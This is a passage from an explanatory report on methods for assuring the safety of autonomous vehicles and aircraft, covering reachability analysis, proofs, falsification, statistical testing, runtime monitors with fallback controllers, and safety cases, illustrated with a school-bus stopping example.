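*Online, Reachability-Aware, Sampling-Based Motion Planning* (Gould, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner that runs this kind of check while a vehicle is moving. The planner generates many possible sequences of steering and acceleration. For each one, it computes bounds on where the vehicle could go under any disturbance within stated limits, and it discards the sequence if those bounds touch an unsafe state. Computing the bounds takes only about twice as long as simulating one run. The method cut safety violations by over 99% in a racing simulation. But the guarantee lasts only as long as the planning horizon, and it covers a patch of ice only if the engineer's limits on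 disturbances allow for ice.

A set that is too large can also make a safe system fail verification. *Fully Automated Verification of Linear Time-Invariant Systems against Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2023) reports that an earlier method classified every problem in one group of benchmarks as unsafe, including the safe ones. The newer method classified all of these problems, which had up to 1,000 state variables, correctly in under a minute each. However, it works only for linear systems, and a car's motion is not linear.

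*SanDRA* (Lin, Illing and Althoff, 2025) applies reachability analysis to driving decisions proposed by a language model. The language model ranks possible actions, and software turns each one into a temporal formula and adds formalised traffic rules. The software then computes which states the car can reach while satisfying both the formula and the rules. If there are none, it rejects the action and tries the next. If it rejects every action, the car follows a fail-safe plan. The computed set is larger than the true one, so an empty set rules an action out, but a non-empty set does not by itself prove that a safe path exists. Lin and colleagues add that the guarantee depends on how accurately the system predicts what other traffic will do.

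Theorem proving needs an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that no later step can break. The braking proof based its invariant on the quantity v² + 2bx, and it covers every speed and braking rate at once. For a more complicated system, finding the invariant can be the hardest part of the proof.

Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, constructed a safe set for a modified F-16 fighter jet. They started with a backup manoeuvre, a level turn through 180 degrees. A state belongs to the safe set if the aircraft could begin the turn there and complete it while staying within all its limits. A height just above the permitted floor may therefore be safe in level flight but not in a steep dive. They proved that the aircraft in their model never leaves this set if software gives the backup manoeuvre enough control near the set's edge.

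During flight testing in September 2024, a pilot deliberately tried to break the limits. The software passed all 14 test points and kept the aircraft within the height limits and the permitted airspace, but the load on the aircraft exceeded its limits by fractions of a g. The software enforced the load limits by capping the command. This is enough in the model, where the aircraft never overshoots a command, but the real actuators are more complicated.

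This was an ordinary mathematical proof. A theorem prover would have checked every step, but the proof would still have relied on the simplified actuators. Sogokon and colleagues regard the assurance from machine-checked proofs as unrivalled, but reported in 2023 that the effort of building them had kept them out of industry. AI systems can now do much of that work, so choosing the right model of the system may become the harder part.

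### Looking for failures and counting them

Falsification doesn't try to cover every case. The program varies the inputs to a simulator to push the robustness value below zero, and stops when it finds a violation. Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak (2026), in *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems*, illustrate this with a simulated car that must not exceed a speed of 120 in its first 20 seconds:

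G[0,20] speed ≤ 120

The program chooses seven throttle settings and three brake settings, spread over 50 seconds. With full throttle for the first three settings and none afterwards, the car reaches a top speed of 119.6 within the 20 seconds, so the robustness value is about 0.4. The car passes 120 later in the run, but the run still satisfies the formula because the 20 seconds are over. With full throttle throughout, the car reaches 120.2 within the 20 seconds, so the robustness value is −0.2 and the run violates the formula.

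Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues used a language model to choose the settings and compared it with the tools in a 2025 competition. The table shows the average number of simulations each method needed to find a violation, over ten attempts:

| Method | Speed rule | One of the rules about gears |
|---|---|---|
| Random settings | None found | 923, in the one attempt that succeeded |
| Best competition tool | 4.8 | 8.7 |
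| Language model | 1.0 | None found |

The language model could use the names "throttle" and "brake" to start with full throttle and no braking. It ranked first or tied for first on 14 of 21 specifications. Yet it never found the gear violation, which the best competition tool found every time. Gears are whole numbers, so the robustness value stays the same over a wide range of settings and gives the search little guidance. The language model also stopped after 100 simulations, while the competition allowed 1,500. Failing to find a violation is therefore weak evidence that none exists, unless one knows how good the search is. The simulator's only inputs are the throttle and the brake, so no search of it could reveal a violation caused by a steep hill.

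Statistical testing needs no model of the car, but it needs an event that someone can recognise and count, such as illegally passing a stopped bus. To conclude with 95% confidence that this happens less than once in 10,000 encounters with stopped buses, a company needs ln(20) × 10,000 ≈ 30,000 encounters without an illegal pass. If one occurs, the company needs about 47,400 encounters in total. A fleet that meets 10,000 stopped buses a day could collect the data within a week.

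The company can't rely on its cars to count illegal passes, because a car that misses the flashing lights doesn't record the pass as illegal. Cameras on the buses would record it. The calculation also assumes that the encounters are independent and that future encounters will resemble past ones, and a software update can undermine the second assumption.

### A simple controller in reserve

A runtime monitor checks the specification while the system operates, so it can use only what has happened so far. It can never detect a violation of F stopped, because that formula sets no deadline, but it can detect a violation of F[0,4] stopped. It can also detect a violation of G (flashing → ¬passing), but only once the car is already passing the bus. To prevent an illegal pass, the monitor must check an earlier condition, such as whether the car still has room to stop.

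It also needs a way to act. In runtime assurance, a simple controller takes over when the monitor detects that the system has reached a boundary. Researchers proposed this arrangement, the simplex architecture, in the 1990s. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), known as F3269, turns it into a framework for aircraft. The standards body ASTM wrote it mainly for uncrewed aircraft, but the parts carry over to the school bus:

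| Part in F3269 | At the school bus |
|---|---|
| Complex function, which nobody has fully assured | The neural network that drives the car |
| Input manager, which checks incoming data | Software that compares the cameras with one another |
| Safety monitor | Software that works out whether the car can still stop in time |
| Switch | Software that decides whose commands reach the brakes |
| Recovery function | A controller that brakes until the car is stationary |

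The specification then covers the boundary. If d is the distance to the bus in metres, the rule is that whenever the lights are flashing and

0.5v + v² / 8 ≥ d − 6

the recovery function controls the brakes. The rule places no conditions on the neural network, so engineers can replace the network without proving the rule again. ASTM lists easier upgrades after certification among the benefits. A separate rule of this kind could have kept Waymo's cars stopped at school buses even after the faulty release, as long as it had priority and the monitor knew the lights were flashing.

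*ASTM F3269*, by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, explains a draft of the current edition of that standard, which they helped to write. Everything except the complex function must meet the level of assurance that the complex function's job demands. For every condition in which the complex function will operate, developers need a monitor that can detect misbehaviour and a recovery function that can keep the system safe. If either is missing, they must add it or forbid operation in that condition. Under this rule, Cruise could not have relied on pulling over as the only recovery after a collision, because pulling over is not safe with a person under the car. But developers can apply the rule only to conditions they have thought of.

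*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the simple controller need not do everything the complex one does. For example, it only has to stop the vehicle when there is a school bus. An aircraft can't stop in the air, so it needs a different recovery. Nagarajan and colleagues describe a German cargo drone whose safety system ends the flight if the drone leaves its permitted area, before it can fly over a populated area.

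The controller doesn't have to take over all at once. The software on the F-16 mixes two commands:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command

λ is close to 0 well inside the safe set and rises to 1 at its edge. The pilot kept some control throughout the height tests, but the aircraft bobbed gently when the pilot kept pushing against a limit. The software also began to intervene quite far from the floor. Singletary and colleagues could reduce the bobbing by giving the backup more control, but the pilot would then have less.

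### False alarms, late switches and bad data

False alarms can waste more time than correct alarms save. Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, studied monitors that stop a simulated robot arm and make it start again. Stopping a doomed attempt saves only the time left before it would have timed out, while stopping a good attempt causes a needless reset and requires a new attempt. Suppose that 14 of 100 attempts fail and that stopping each one early saves a fifth of the time a needless reset wastes. The total time saved then equals the time wasted by 14 × 0.2 = 2.8 needless resets among the 86 good attempts, a false-alarm rate of 3.3%.

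These numbers are invented, but the real results were similar. Even an ideal monitor that spotted every failure at once would save time only if it raised false alarms on no more than 2.0% to 3.3% of good attempts. One real monitor, set to a false-alarm rate of about 5%, caused more delay than having no monitor. The study counts only delays, though, and many more false alarms would be acceptable if a failure could injure someone.

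Driving monitors can have much higher false-alarm rates. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) tests monitors that compare a car's written reasoning with the path it plans. One group of these monitors caught 5 or 6 of 9 unsafe plans, but also raised alarms on 28 to 44 of 91 safe ones. Ordinary safety monitors caught at most 4 of the 9 unsafe plans. A car that braked for a third of its safe plans would be unusable and would endanger the traffic behind it.

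*Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) describes a monitor that mathematically limits false alarms about a safety boundary a computer has learned. If the boundary is valid, the chance of any alarm during a whole run stays below a figure the engineer chooses, such as 5%. The engineer can also make alarms harder to trigger early in the run, but the warning may then come later if the boundary is wrong.

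An alarm can also come too late. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues restarted failed attempts from many points along the way. In one test with 66 failures, they found only 14 where carrying on from some point had at least a 50% chance of success. Adding a scripted recovery movement as a second option raised the number to 34. In the other 32, neither response had a 50% chance at any point they tested.

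*AutoAgent0* (2026) shows two other causes of delay in simulated driving. One monitor could intervene only after three warnings in a row, but the warnings did not last that long, and the car hit a pedestrian. The planner for the school bus runs the same risk because it also waits for three reports in a row. The second case shows that a monitor needs the authority to overrule the planner as well as the ability to detect danger. When animals were crossing the road, a monitor based on Responsibility-Sensitive Safety requested braking, but the software that chose between plans selected the original one because it had a higher score.

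A well-timed alarm can bring a large benefit. *Dual Stress* (2026) re-ran 85 simulated collisions with full braking from the moment of the alarm, and the car avoided 82 of them. The same braking has not yet been tried at moments without an alarm, so it is unclear how much of the benefit came from the alarm's timing. The paper also tested the monitor with delayed, noisy and missing measurements, which matters because a monitor can act only on the data it receives. If the monitor and the driving software share a detector that misses the flashing lights, both will fail.

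### Joining the pieces in a safety case

No single specification covers the brakes, the detector, the planner and the remote staff. A safety case joins the partial specifications into one argument. UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, requires a safety case for driverless vehicles and lists what it must address, but does not set a required level of driving performance. SACE, the University of York's companion method to AMLAS, starts from the operating context and the hazardous scenarios in it. Developers derive safety requirements from these, carry them through into the design and verify the result. They must argue separately that the system stays safe when it leaves its operating context.

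Such guidance often uses general words. The Safety Critical Systems Club (2020), a British professional network, lists objectives such as acquiring and controlling data "appropriately", and expects developers to explain and justify their interpretation of the word. This lets one document cover cars and medical software, but it leaves much of the specifying to developers.

The UN regulation also relies on a safety case, which Siddartha Khastgir, quoted in the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026), calls a departure from traditional vehicle regulation. Regulators generally ask for several kinds of evidence, because each has gaps:

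| Evidence | What it can show at the school bus | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Audit | The company looks for hazards and controls software changes | Whether the cars actually stop |
| Simulation | Behaviour in thousands of combinations of speed, distance and light | Anything the simulator leaves out |
| Track tests | How real brakes and sensors perform in arranged cases | Cases nobody arranged |
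| Road tests | Behaviour among real drivers and children | Rare events |
| Reports from service | How often failures occur, and new kinds of failure | Failures that nobody notices or reports |

An unstated assumption can invalidate the argument even if every piece of evidence is sound. Suppose a company proves that its car stops 6 metres short of a bus if the detector reports the bus three times by the time the car is 33.6 metres away. Tests on recordings show that the detector almost always does this, and track tests confirm the braking. But all the recordings come from straight roads, where the bus is visible from at least 50 metres.

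On a bend, a hedge hides the bus until it is 30 metres away. The car travels 2.6 metres between the first report and the third, then 27.6 metres while it reacts and stops, so it needs 30.2 metres and ends up level with the back of the bus. The proof is still valid and the test results are still true, but the assumption connecting them, that the car can detect the bus from far enough away, failed. Once someone writes that assumption down, the remedy is fairly simple, because the car would stop in time at 11 m/s (40 km/h).

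### Proof or experience?

Luckcuck and colleagues argue that testing and simulation alone cannot show that autonomous robots are correct or provide enough evidence to certify them. The best argument for proof is that it covers every case in the model, including combinations nobody would think to test. It also requires engineers to state their assumptions. A program that checked rules against each other might have found the wrong priority behind Waymo's first school bus recall before any car reached a street.

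*Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (Chance, Abeywickrama and colleagues, 2023) reports the view that proving a complex, highly automated system correct at design time is intractable, so some checking must happen in operation. The best argument for testing and monitoring is that real streets contain things nobody modelled. For example, a proof about the software in Waymo's cars would not have covered the remote assistant's wrong answer in Austin. Statistics from service also reflect the behaviour of every component, whether or not anyone can specify it.

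Proof and learning from service each have a serious weakness. People can prove the wrong theorem about an unrealistic model, as the F-16's load limits showed on a small scale. Learning from service exposes the public to each fault before the company fixes it.

Chance and colleagues recommend combining evidence from different methods. This works best when the methods don't share assumptions. In the hedge example, a simulation with only straight roads would have agreed with the proof and the recordings, and all three would have been wrong about the bend.

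The two sides still disagree about whether a regulator should allow a car on the road when nobody can prove much about its main driving software. Runtime assurance makes approval easier to accept where a simple controller can always reach safety, as it usually can by stopping behind a bus. On a motorway, stopping may cause a crash, so the case for approval depends much more on testing and on the car's record in service.
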